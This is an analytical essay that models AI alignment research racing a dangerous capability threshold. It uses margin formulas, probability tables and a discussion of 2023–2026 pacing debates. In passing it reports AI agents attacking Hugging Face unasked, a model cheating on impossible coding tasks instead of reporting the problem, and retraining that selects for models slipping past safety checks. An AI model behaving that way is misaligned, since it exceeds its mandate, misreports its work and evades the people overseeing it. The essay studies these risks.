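# Models of AI safety research racing a dangerous capability threshold

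## What the models assume

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users and designers intend. Today's systems often fail to do so, mostly without lasting harm. Much AI safety research stems from the worry that a sufficiently capable future system with goals at odds with people's might permanently take power from humans. Much of the planning around that worry relies on a simple picture in which alignment research and AI capabilities are both advancing, and what matters is which reaches a certain point first.

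A deadline model turns the picture into a rule: the outcome is good if a usable alignment solution exists before AI reaches a dangerous level of capability, and catastrophic otherwise. "Catastrophic" is meant strongly. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, keep the word for events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. The rule needs four quantities:

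- The threshold date, C, is the date on which AI reaches the capability level at which an unaligned system causes catastrophe.
- The solution date, A, is the date on which researchers find a sufficient alignment solution.
- The deployment lag, L, is the time from finding the solution to its use in every system that could cause the catastrophe.
- The margin, M, is the time to spare: M = C − A − L. The outcome is good if M is positive.

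For illustration, suppose that AI reaches the threshold in 6 years and researchers find a solution in 10, with no lag. The margin is 6 − 10 − 0 = −4 years, so the outcome is catastrophic. People can help through capability delay, which is any change that moves the threshold date later, or safety acceleration, which is any change that moves the solution date earlier. The table gives both as fixed numbers of years.

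| Case | C | A | L | M | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6 | 10 | 0 | −4 | catastrophic |
| 3 years of capability delay | 9 | 10 | 0 | −1 | catastrophic |
| 5 years of capability delay | 11 | 10 | 0 | +1 | good |
| 5 years of safety acceleration | 6 | 5 | 0 | +1 | good |
| 5 years of capability delay, 2-year lag | 11 | 10 | 2 | −1 | catastrophic |

Three years of delay postpones the catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. Five years of delay prevents it, as does completing the safety work five years sooner, because adding a year to C and subtracting a year from A change M by the same amount. The two changes may still differ in value, depending on what else each affects. If a safety solution protects people only once it is in use, and putting it into use takes two years, a five-year change to either date is no longer enough.

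### From a principle to a date

The idea of a race between safety research and dangerous capabilities is older than today's AI companies. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should speed up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive and doesn't require specific dates.

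In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) within four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, make sure it was aligned, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on the harder problem. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike dated the target to mid-2027 and spoke of "differentially accelerating alignment progress", which is Bostrom's principle applied inside one laboratory.

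OpenAI had set A, its target date for a solution, at mid-2027. It had no firm value for C, the date superintelligence arrives, but believed this could happen this decade. If superintelligence came at the end of 2029, a team that met its target would have about two and a half years to get the solution into use. If it came in 2026, the solution would be too late even if the team met its target.

The effort lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned those who remained. Citing half a dozen anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got anything close to the promised share. One source said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's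 request for comment. After the breakup, Lawfare described the team's job as solving the alignment problem before a highly dangerous and uncontrollable system arrived. That is a deadline model, and the episode illustrates that a date for A means little without the resources to meet it.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. There is a capability level beyond which an unaligned system is catastrophic.
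2. When AI reaches that level, alignment is either sufficient or not.
3. If it is not sufficient, catastrophe follows by default.
4. People can move the solution date and the threshold date separately.

The idea of a dangerous capability level had a real test case in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the possible damage would keep growing after that.

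This supports the premise in one way, since harm rises with capability if misalignment is held fixed. But it rises by degrees, and it's hard to say where the threshold lies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two complications. First, the first AI of human-level generality might be safe enough while a more powerful successor is not, so the danger would come well after the date people were watching for. Second, power may depend on the size of a lead. A state with AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. They make this point about states, but it also seems to apply to a rogue system facing defenders who have AI of nearly the same strength.

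The way out is to give up the single line. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, works with a toy model in which each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could develop or deploy safely. Development is safe if and only if the safety range stays above the frontier. The race then repeats at every level. Write C(k) for the date on which AI reaches level k, and A(k) and L(k) for the solution date and the lag at that level. Safety requires

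C(k) − A(k) − L(k) > 0 for every dangerous level k.

A deadline model with one threshold keeps only the capability level where safety research has the smallest margin. That seems a reasonable simplification as long as one remembers that the race continues after the tightest point anyone foresaw, and that an extra year that helps at one level may do nothing at another.

### What counts as solved

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has objected that "solving the alignment problem" isn't a very clear way to describe the goal. He compares it to asking whether engineers will solve the "rocket alignment problem" before they first launch a moon rocket. He thinks the interesting question is whether the rocket gets to the moon, which it can do even if there was no particular moment when the problem was solved. He also doubts that aligning the first human-level AI is obviously the goal, and suggests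 that what matters may be the proportion of AI-controlled resources that end up serving human purposes.

A deadline model requires a sufficient level of safety for particular systems at a particular date, which is less than a solution in the textbook sense. The rocket example fits this requirement because on any given launch day the guidance is either good enough for the trip or it isn't, and A is the first day on which it is. The proportion of resources is harder to fit because it can be anywhere between nothing and everything. Somebody has to choose a cut-off before A is defined, and different people will choose differently.

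Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give some idea of what "sufficient" might look like in practice. A safety case is a structured argument that a developer's AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they distinguish four kinds of argument that it could use:

- the systems are unable to cause a catastrophe at all;
- control measures around them are strong enough;
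- the systems could do harm but are trustworthy;
- credible AI advisors, to whom humans can defer, vouch for them (for AI much more powerful than today's).

Inability means that C has not come yet. Control measures could contain even an unaligned system, so a developer might reach A through control without aligning the system. "Alignment solution" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what has to arrive in time.

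It is worse if the threshold arrives and nobody can tell whether safety is sufficient. OpenAI's definition of a solution required evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says the plan to align stronger AIs with the help of weaker ones will probably end in "a fairly ambiguous situation", in which people must either gamble on deploying superhuman AI or block it. If developers have a method that works but need two years to convince themselves of it, the model can count those two years in the lag L. But developers who wrongly believe that their method is sufficient will go ahead with a negative margin, and no adjustment to L captures that mistake.

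Partial safety measures also fit poorly into a model with a yes-or-no outcome. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes catching and fixing misalignment without first solving alignment. Developers would build half a dozen or so largely independent checks (audits of a model's internals, attempts to provoke bad behavior, monitoring after release), retrain whenever a check turns up a warning sign, and repeat. A known weakness is that each round of retraining selects slightly for models that slip past the checks. The proposal also targets systems at about human-expert level, and Anthropic expects its assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people do. In a deadline model, such measures push the threshold date later, because it then takes a more capable system to do unrecoverable damage. They may also bring the solution date forward, because safely usable AI can do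 alignment research. A modeler who finds even this too crude can replace the yes-or-no outcome with a probability of catastrophe that falls as safety improves. Extra time then has some value even when the solution still comes after the threshold.

### Whether failure means catastrophe

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks that alignment is much easier than people expected, because developers can fail at it many times and learn from each failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his reasons: new models are so expensive, improve so slowly during training and follow such a smooth trend that no single one will give a decisive advantage. But these failures happen before the threshold. Beyond it, developers can learn from a mistake only if someone can still correct it. If Garriga-Alonso is right, his reasons suggest that AI will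 approach the threshold slowly and visibly, which is good news about A, but they do not show that a failure beyond the threshold would be mild.

An estimate by David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts more pressure on the premise. In January 2026, Transformer reports, he cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Without further progress a solution that does not exist yet never comes, and a strict deadline model then makes catastrophe certain once AI reaches the threshold. Dalrymple might mean that today's methods are probably sufficient, in which case A lies in the past. Or he might mean that insufficient alignment usually isn't fatal. The second reading is easy to build in. Let f be the probability that a negative margin really ends in catastrophe:

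risk = f × P(M ≤ 0), where P(M ≤ 0) is the probability that the margin is not positive.

The strict model sets f to 1. If f is 0.08 instead, a year of capability delay and a year of safety acceleration each prevent only 8% as much risk as in the strict model. This doesn't change which of the two is better, provided that f is the same for both.

A positive margin doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Takeover by a misaligned system is one of five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, and the only one that alignment removes by itself. People could still use aligned AI to seize power. States could start a preventive war to stop a rival from getting it. Repeated disruptions could add up to a collapse, and humans could gradually hand over control to systems that each behave as intended. The deadline model can reasonably cover takeover alone and leave the other risks to separate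 accounts, but those risks affect how a year of capability delay compares with a year of faster alignment research. The delay gives lawmakers and diplomats more time to act, which faster alignment research mostly doesn't, although aligned AI might help them somewhat once it exists.

### Moving one date without the other

The premise that people can move the two dates separately may fail because alignment researchers need AI systems to study. Results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and the strong ones may themselves become useful as researchers. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. He compares working on the alignment risks of the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If alignment research depended completely on frontier models, delaying C by a year would also delay A by a year, and the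 margin would not change.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of this but argue that slower development still gives safety researchers more time with each generation of models, even if they can do nothing useful without the latest ones. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, for example, researchers get half as much time with each generation before a more capable one replaces it. So the premise is false if it means that one date can stay fixed while the other moves. The argument needs only the weaker premise that people can change the gap between the two dates, which looks plausible for a slowdown that comes once the models worth studying exist.

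### The argument in 2026

At the start of 2026, some researchers thought that the solution date was close or had already passed. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default*, argues that models keep getting better at following their developers' intent as developers train them harder, whereas the classic theory predicted they would get worse. He points out that their written reasoning is mostly honest and that nobody has caught them planning a takeover in it. He also cites an experiment in which training against a lie detector cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. The first commenters weren't convinced. One cited a test by Anthropic in which its Claude Opus 4.5 model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, despite instructions to report the problem instead.

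Leike, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, had better data and drew a more careful conclusion in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He relied on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave in staged scenarios and a third judges the result. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal over six months in 2025, and he had never been more optimistic. But he called this alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team had made little progress on supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer. He too reasoned from a deadline, because he thought automating AI research might leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

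The two camps disagree less about current models than the titles suggest. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also thinks most of them are pretty well aligned. The camps disagree about whether the methods will work on systems smarter than the people overseeing them, and good behavior from today's models is weak evidence on that. Others accept that the problem is solvable but doubt companies will solve it in time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in Transformer, in effect, that people shouldn't expect safe AI without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

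All of that was before the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of its own models getting out of control as "low", up from "very low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei's essay, published on September 12, cites the attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors, which he thinks has sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly, but not to stop. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he has in mind more work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), more testing and more careful operations. The heads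 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the general direction of his proposal within days.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also models rules for pacing AI development. He thinks that reaching very small risk would take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

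In terms of a deadline model, Amodei and Lifland disagree about the margin, M. A two-year delay changes the outcome only if M would otherwise lie between −2 and 0, so anyone who expects two years to remove most of the risk must think that the solution will be less than two years late. With the dates used above, a threshold in 6 years and a solution in 10, a two-year delay moves the margin from −4 to −2 and the catastrophe still happens. If the solution were due in seven and a half years instead, the same delay would prevent the catastrophe.

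## When a year of delay equals a year of faster safety research

In that last case, with the threshold in 6 years and the solution in 7.5, researchers could also prevent the catastrophe by finding the solution two years sooner. For any pair of dates, delaying the threshold works as well as finding the solution sooner by the same number of years, even if nobody knows either date. But this holds only if changing one date doesn't change the other, and people often mean something else by "a year of faster safety research".

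### The proof

In any one possible future, the margin is M = C − A − L. Adding d years to C or subtracting d years from A raises the margin to M + d, so either change has the same effect on whether that future succeeds. If we don't know which future will occur, we can assign each a probability, and the chance of success is the total probability of the futures with a positive margin. Either change turns failure into success in exactly the futures that would have failed by less than d years, so it raises the chance of success by P(−d < M ≤ 0).

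This holds however the dates are distributed and whether or not they are independent. In the invented example below, which has no lag, the dates are early or late together, perhaps because the same advances speed up both kinds of research.

| Future | Probability | C | A | M | M with the threshold a year later or the solution a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
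| Middling | 50% | 6 | 10 | −4 | −3 |
| Slow | 20% | 20 | 14 | +6 | +7 |

Either change raises the chance of success from 20% to 50%. This gain of 30 percentage points is large for one year because so much of the probability is on a near miss. With less probability there, both changes would help less, but they would still help equally.

The proof requires each change to be a pure shift, which moves one date and leaves the other where it was. For a delay, this means that safety researchers keep working at their usual pace through the extra year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this assumption. It uses a model by Gan of the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, safety research continues during a pause in capability research and builds up a stock of knowledge that makes each later system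 less dangerous.

Real pauses may not work like that, because a shutdown of nearly all AI development could also stop much of the alignment research. Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that restraint is difficult partly because it has to let this research continue. He also thinks that time still matters if AI systems do most of the alignment work, so automating the research doesn't make delay irrelevant.

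Accelerating safety research is a pure shift only if the research doesn't also bring the threshold closer. Some research might, for instance if a better way of supervising AI systems also makes them more capable. A project that brings the solution forward by 12 months and the threshold forward by 5 months adds 7 months to the margin, so it is worth as much as a 7-month delay.

### Three meanings of faster safety research

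In the simplest sense, a year of faster safety research means that the solution arrives a year earlier. The proof then applies unchanged, and a year of safety acceleration exactly equals a year of capability delay. But nobody can set the date of the solution, so funders and companies can only try to change how fast the research goes.

Suppose that research runs a fraction h faster from now until the solution arrives. Work that would have taken A years then takes A/(1 + h) years. With no lag, the solution comes in time if

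A/(1 + h) < C, which is the same as A < (1 + h)C.

A permanent 10% speed-up in safety research prevents catastrophe in the same futures as delaying the threshold by 10% of the time left. That delay is 0.6 years if the threshold is 6 years away and 2 years if it is 20 years away. With a deployment lag, the equivalent delay shrinks to h(C − L), where h is the speed-up, C is the time until the threshold and L is the lag, because faster research doesn't make deployment faster. If the threshold is 6 years away and deployment takes 2, the 10% speed-up is equivalent to a delay of 0.4 years.

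The two changes lead to the same outcome but usually not to the same margin between the solution and the threshold. If the threshold is 6 years away and the solution 6.5, speeding up research by 10% brings the solution forward to 5.9 years, and a delay of 0.6 years moves the threshold to 6.6, so either change prevents the catastrophe. If the solution is instead 10 years away, the speed-up saves 0.9 years, more than the 0.6 years gained from the delay, but neither change is enough.

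A one-year delay has the same effect as permanently speeding up safety research by 5% when the threshold is 20 years away, 17% when it is 6 years away and 50% when it is 2 years away. The closer the threshold, the harder it is to match a year of delay by making researchers more productive.

The same rule applies to slowdowns. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Einhorn argued that slowing alignment research by some factor carries the same risk as shortening AI timelines by that factor. He was objecting to a trade-off in which researchers would share ideas more slowly to make one particular threat easier to handle. He guessed that this might slow research by a factor of 2.5, in which case a threshold 10 years away might as well be 4 years away. He admitted that the number, which he took from the growth of the US economy since 1985, was "a bit slapped together", but the conversion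 is right as long as there is no lag.

Faster capability research leaves less time for alignment research. In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If AI as a whole moved toward the threshold twice as fast as assumed, 6 years would become 3, and alignment research would have to go twice as fast to keep the same chance of success.

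### A single year of doubled research

Faster research may mean a temporary burst, as when a funder doubles the research effort for a year and then the money runs out. To estimate the value of such a burst, suppose that the solution and the threshold arrive at constant continuous rates of 5% and 10% a year, however long people have already waited. (At a continuous rate of 10% a year, the chance that the threshold arrives within the first year is 9.5%.) Suppose also that there is no lag and that the outcome is good if the solution comes first.

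With no help, the chance of success is the solution's share of the combined rate: 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10) = 33.3%.

During a one-year delay, the threshold can't arrive, and researchers have a 4.9% chance of finding the solution. If they don't find it, the ordinary race starts a year late, with the usual one-in-three chance of success. The total chance of success is 4.9% + 95.1% × 1/3 = 36.6%.

If research instead runs at twice the usual rate for the first year, the solution and the threshold both arrive at a rate of 10% a year during that year. The chance that at least one arrives that year is 18.1%, and the solution comes first in half of those cases, or 9.1% of all cases. In the other 81.9%, the ordinary race begins after a year, and the solution has a 1/3 chance of winning it. The overall chance that the solution comes first is therefore 9.1% + 81.9% × 1/3 = 36.4%.

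The table adds two permanent speed-ups for comparison.

| Change | Chance of success | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | |
| Threshold one year later | 36.6% | 3.3 |
| Solution one year earlier | 36.6% | 3.3 |
| Research rate doubled for the first year | 36.4% | 3.0 |
| Research 10% faster throughout | 35.5% | 2.2 |
| Research rate doubled throughout | 50.0% | 16.7 |

The burst falls slightly short of the delay only because the threshold might arrive before the burst ends. The research stock is the safety research accumulated so far, measured in years of work at today's rate. If the threshold was going to arrive in 5 years, either a one-year delay or a burst in the first year would let researchers add 6 years of work to the stock before the threshold. If it was going to arrive in 6 months, the delay would give them 18 months of work but the burst only 12, because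 the threshold would arrive halfway through the burst. If everyone knew that the threshold was more than a year away, the burst and the delay would be worth exactly the same, at least in a field that isn't growing.

In this race, the 10% speed-up helps about as much as two-thirds of a year of delay. It changes the outcome only when safety research and the dangerous capability would have arrived at nearly the same time. In this example, such close finishes come 6.7 years from now on average, and 10% of that is about two-thirds of a year.

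The timing of the extra year also matters. A burst or a pause that starts 4 years from now will often come too late to matter, since there is only a 55% chance that the race will still be undecided. The burst would add 1.7 points and the pause 1.8. A safety program that starts today therefore can't be compared directly with a pause that starts in 2030, even if both last a year.

### Effort is not speed

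So far h has measured how much faster the research goes, but a 10% speed-up usually takes more than 10% extra effort. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through a scenario in which safety research starts with 5% of a lab's computing power. Giving it all of the lab's computing power, 20 times as much, multiplies the speed of learning by only 0.5 + 0.5√20, or about 2.74. By the same formula, a 10% speed-up takes 44% more computing power, and doubling the speed for a year takes nine times as much, or 45% of the lab's total, during that year. These numbers follow from judgments by the AI Futures Project and from assumptions about the shape of the curve, and the paper doesn't offer them as estimates.

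Diminishing returns to computing power also limit how much delay a lab gets by cutting capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a lab that halves the share of computing power it spends on capability research still progresses at 71% of its old pace. At that pace, 18 months of progress would take about 25 months. But computing power keeps growing, so *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the figure at about 22 months. The delay is therefore about 4 months, rather than the 18 months it would be if halving the share doubled the time.

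So a 10% increase in the safety budget is equivalent to a 10% cut in capability spending only if their effects on C and A match. It's also hard to change one budget without changing the other, because computing power for safety has to come from somewhere. If a lab takes it from capability research, both dates move in the helpful direction, and the year gained can't be clearly attributed to either delay or faster safety research.

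### What breaks the equivalence

Each row below starts from a change that should have added one year to the margin.

| What happens | What the year really adds | Which side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers later make up a fraction r of the delay | The delay adds 1 − r years | Safety acceleration |
| A rival reaches the threshold while the leader waits | The delay adds at most the leader's lead | Safety acceleration |
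| Safety research loses a fraction s of its progress during the delayed year | The delay adds 1 − s years | Safety acceleration |
| Developers use the delay to do extra safety research | The delay adds more than a year | Capability delay |
| The solution has an earliest possible date | Faster research adds less than a year, or nothing | Capability delay |
| AI is already dangerous before the threshold | The delay adds a year, but also a year of exposure | Safety acceleration |

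These effects can add up. If a company pauses for 12 months, makes up 4 of them afterwards and loses 3 months of safety progress in the process, the pause helps as much as finding the solution 5 months sooner.

**Developers catch up on part of the delay.** In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to work on security and alignment. Lifland reports that in his group's model, a six-week pause in this kind of training, with other research and development continuing, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the threshold is 6 years away, a delay of 2 to 3 days is worth about as much as making all alignment research 0.1% faster. The security and alignment work done during the six weeks could easily matter more than the delay.

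Other rules delay the threshold for much longer. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new frontier model to improve the next ones. Lifland's group projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These medians are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the length of the wait seems to be a poor guide to how far a rule moves the threshold. A wait that applies to every new model slows the process in which each model helps to build the next, while postponing a single training run leaves most of that process going.

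Developers may win back some of a delay once a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limiting the computing power used for training leads to rapid progress later if and only if progress can largely catch up with where it would have been and either the limit suddenly ends or someone evades it. The term "overhang" refers to this built-up potential for fast progress. In the debate about the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, one critic agreed that pausing and then removing all limits makes a sudden jump more likely, but objected that nobody was proposing to do that.

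There isn't much historical evidence for a catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found only one case, the land speed record, in which faster growth followed an outside interruption. Jet-powered cars began a period of rapid progress in that record in 1963. Few people were spending much money on it, and the analysis suggests that someone might have tried a jet engine earlier in a more important technology. Progress in optical cables stalled and then returned to its old trend, but the pause came from within the industry. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that developers wouldn't make up for a pause in AI, since AI attracts far more money than land speed records and may recover faster. The equivalence between delay and faster safety research fails completely only if developers make up all the lost time.

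**A rival gets there first.** The threshold date is the date on which anyone reaches the threshold. If the leader would reach it at C₁ and the next developer at C₂, a delay of d years by the leader alone gives

C = min(C₁ + d, C₂),

that is, whichever date comes first. WPXI reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those numbers, if the leading company waited a whole year on its own, the threshold would move by only a few months. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", because a developer has only as much time to spend as its lead provides. An agreement that slows everyone doesn't have this problem. Safety research doesn't get around it entirely, since a solution that one company keeps to itself won't make its rivals' systems any safer.

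**Safety research changes speed during the delay.** It might slow down if researchers lose access to the newest models, or speed up because a company that has stopped capability research can move people and computing power to safety. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause that moves all the computing power for capability research into safety makes learning 2.16 times as fast, so each month of the pause gives 2.16 months of safety progress at the old rate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect less competition to have a similar effect, because a fierce race gives developers reasons to put human and AI labor into capabilities instead of safety. Whether safety research speeds up or slows down overall depends on what people do with the pause.

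**No one can find a solution before today.** This limit doesn't matter without a deployment lag, because a solution found today is in place before any future threshold. But if the threshold is 1 year away and deployment takes 2 years, even a solution found today will be in place a year too late, and only delaying the threshold helps.

The earliest possible date may also lie well in the future. The essay *A note about differential technological development* imagines that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those years in parallel, in pieces that take 5 years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people doesn't speed up any of them. Even with unlimited money, the solution would take 25 years. If such an AI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings the AI 2 years closer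 makes success impossible, because the AI would arrive a year before the 25-year pieces could be finished. The essay uses this example to argue against researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment more.

The example is invented, and several commenters doubted that alignment research looks like it. One pointed out that the essay's examples of slow, step-by-step work come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can divide up their work, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Another commenter suggested that a practical craft of alignment, without a full theory, might be enough to align early systems, which could then help align later ones. A third asked whether building the AI also includes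 steps that more people can't speed up. If so, research that advances only the other steps wouldn't bring the threshold any closer.

These points all seem fair, and they mostly concern the earliest date research could produce a solution. If that date is well before the threshold, it makes little difference. If it is after the threshold, more money for alignment can't prevent the catastrophe unless someone also delays capabilities. Diminishing returns can have a similar effect even if every part of the work can go faster. For example, if a solution is 10 years away at the current pace and research can go at most 2.74 times as fast, it still takes about 3.7 years, which is too slow for a threshold 3 years away.

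A deadline model treats the world as safe from AI takeover until C, so waiting does no harm by itself. Gan's model includes danger before C. Its state hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accrues every month. Its step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Delay reduces the step hazard, because people know more about safety by the time they take each step, but it also prolongs exposure to the state hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that if all the danger is a constant state hazard and safety knowledge grows steadily with time, another month of delay raises the total risk. In the paper's calibration, delay does net harm once state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the danger at full speed. Faster safety research lowers both hazards without prolonging exposure.

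### Equal benefit is not equal cost

Even when a year of delay and a year of faster safety research prevent the same amount of risk, one may be much easier to achieve. Suppose that 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on capabilities, and that each field's speed is proportional to the number of people in it. Hiring 30 more alignment researchers would make alignment research 10% faster. Making the time before the threshold 10% longer would require about 2,700 capability researchers to quit. Hiring looks far easier than persuading that many people to leave, though it may be hard to find another 30 people who are good at alignment research. A law that limits computing power could also slow down all 30,000 capability researchers without persuading any of them.

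The same arithmetic applies to an individual choosing between safety research and AI policy. In a field of 300 equally productive people, one more researcher speeds up the work by 1/300. If the threshold is 6 years away, that is worth as much as delaying it by about a week. Policy work is therefore the better choice if six years of it would be likely to delay the threshold by more than a week. That is easy to achieve for someone with real influence over a law or a treaty, but hard if the work would have no effect on what companies do.

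The equivalence also covers only the chance of success, but timing matters too, and the two changes affect it differently. If the threshold is 6 years away and the solution 10, a one-year delay postpones the catastrophe by a year, while research that finishes a year sooner, in year 9, is still too late to help. If the solution was going to arrive in time anyway, the delay makes people wait another year for the benefits of advanced AI, while faster safety research doesn't.

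## What a year is worth when both dates are uncertain

If people knew exactly when safety research would be finished and when AI would reach the dangerous threshold, an extra year would either prevent the catastrophe or change nothing. Nobody knows either date, so an extra year raises the chance of a good outcome by an amount that depends on how likely it is that the research would otherwise finish less than a year too late.

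Suppose the threshold is still 6 years away and the solution 10, but only on average, with standard deviations of 4 and 8 years. Both dates follow normal distributions (bell curves), which put about two-thirds of the probability within one standard deviation of the average. The dates are independent, and there is no lag. These numbers are for illustration and aren't a forecast.

The margin M then follows a normal distribution too. Its mean is 6 − 10 = −4 years. The squares of the two standard deviations add up, so its standard deviation is √(4² + 8²) = √80, or about 8.9 years. The chance of success is

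P(M > 0) = Φ(−4/8.9) = 33%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

A shift of d years rescues the futures that would have failed by less than d years. When d is small, their total probability is about d × g(0), where g(0) is the probability density of the margin at zero, meaning the probability per year of margin right at the line between failure and success. For a normal margin with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

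g(0) = exp(−μ²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

With μ = −4 and σ = 8.9, this comes to 0.040 per year. A year is therefore worth about 4.0 percentage points, and a month about a third of a point. (A full year actually adds 4.1 points, because the density rises slightly as the average margin gets closer to zero.)

The formula contains only the square of μ, so a small shift is worth the same whether the solution is expected before the threshold or the same number of years after it. Someone who expects the solution 4 years before the threshold, with the same spread, puts the chance of success at 67% instead of 33%, but should work just as hard to gain another month.

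### The value peaks when the uncertainty matches the gap

The next table keeps the average margin at −4 years and changes only its standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the margin | Chance of success | Value of a small shift, in points per year | Gain from one full year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 42% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8.9 years | 33% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 4 years | 16% | 6.0 | 6.8 |
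| 1 year | 0.003% | 0.01 | 0.13 |

As certainty increases, an extra year becomes more valuable at first and then nearly worthless. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the probability is spread so widely that little of it lies near zero, where one more year could change the outcome. If the standard deviation is 1 year, almost all of the probability lies close to −4, so the solution is almost surely about four years late and one more year would help little.

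To find the peak, take the logarithm of g(0), differentiate it with respect to σ and set the result to zero:

−1/σ + μ²/σ³ = 0, which gives σ = |μ|.

So a small shift is worth most when the standard deviation equals the size of the expected gap, here 4 years. A full-year shift is worth most when the standard deviation is about 3.5 years. At the peak for a small shift, g(0) is 0.242/|μ|. If the margin is normal, a small shift is therefore worth at most about 24/|μ| percentage points per year, with |μ| in years. That is 12 points per year for a two-year gap and 2.4 for a ten-year gap.

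More uncertainty about the dates makes an extra year more valuable only while the standard deviation is smaller than the expected gap. In the standing example, the standard deviation is already more than twice the gap, so further uncertainty lowers the value of a year.

Most of that doubt comes from the solution date, which accounts for 64 of the 80 units of variance (the square of the standard deviation). If forecasters learned that the threshold was exactly 6 years away, the standard deviation of the margin would fall only from 8.9 to 8 years, and the value of a year would rise from 4.0 to 4.4 points. If they instead learned that the solution was exactly 10 years away, the standard deviation would fall to 4 years, and the value of a year would reach its peak of 6.0 points. Yet forecasters have spent far more effort predicting when AI will become dangerous than when alignment will be good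 enough.

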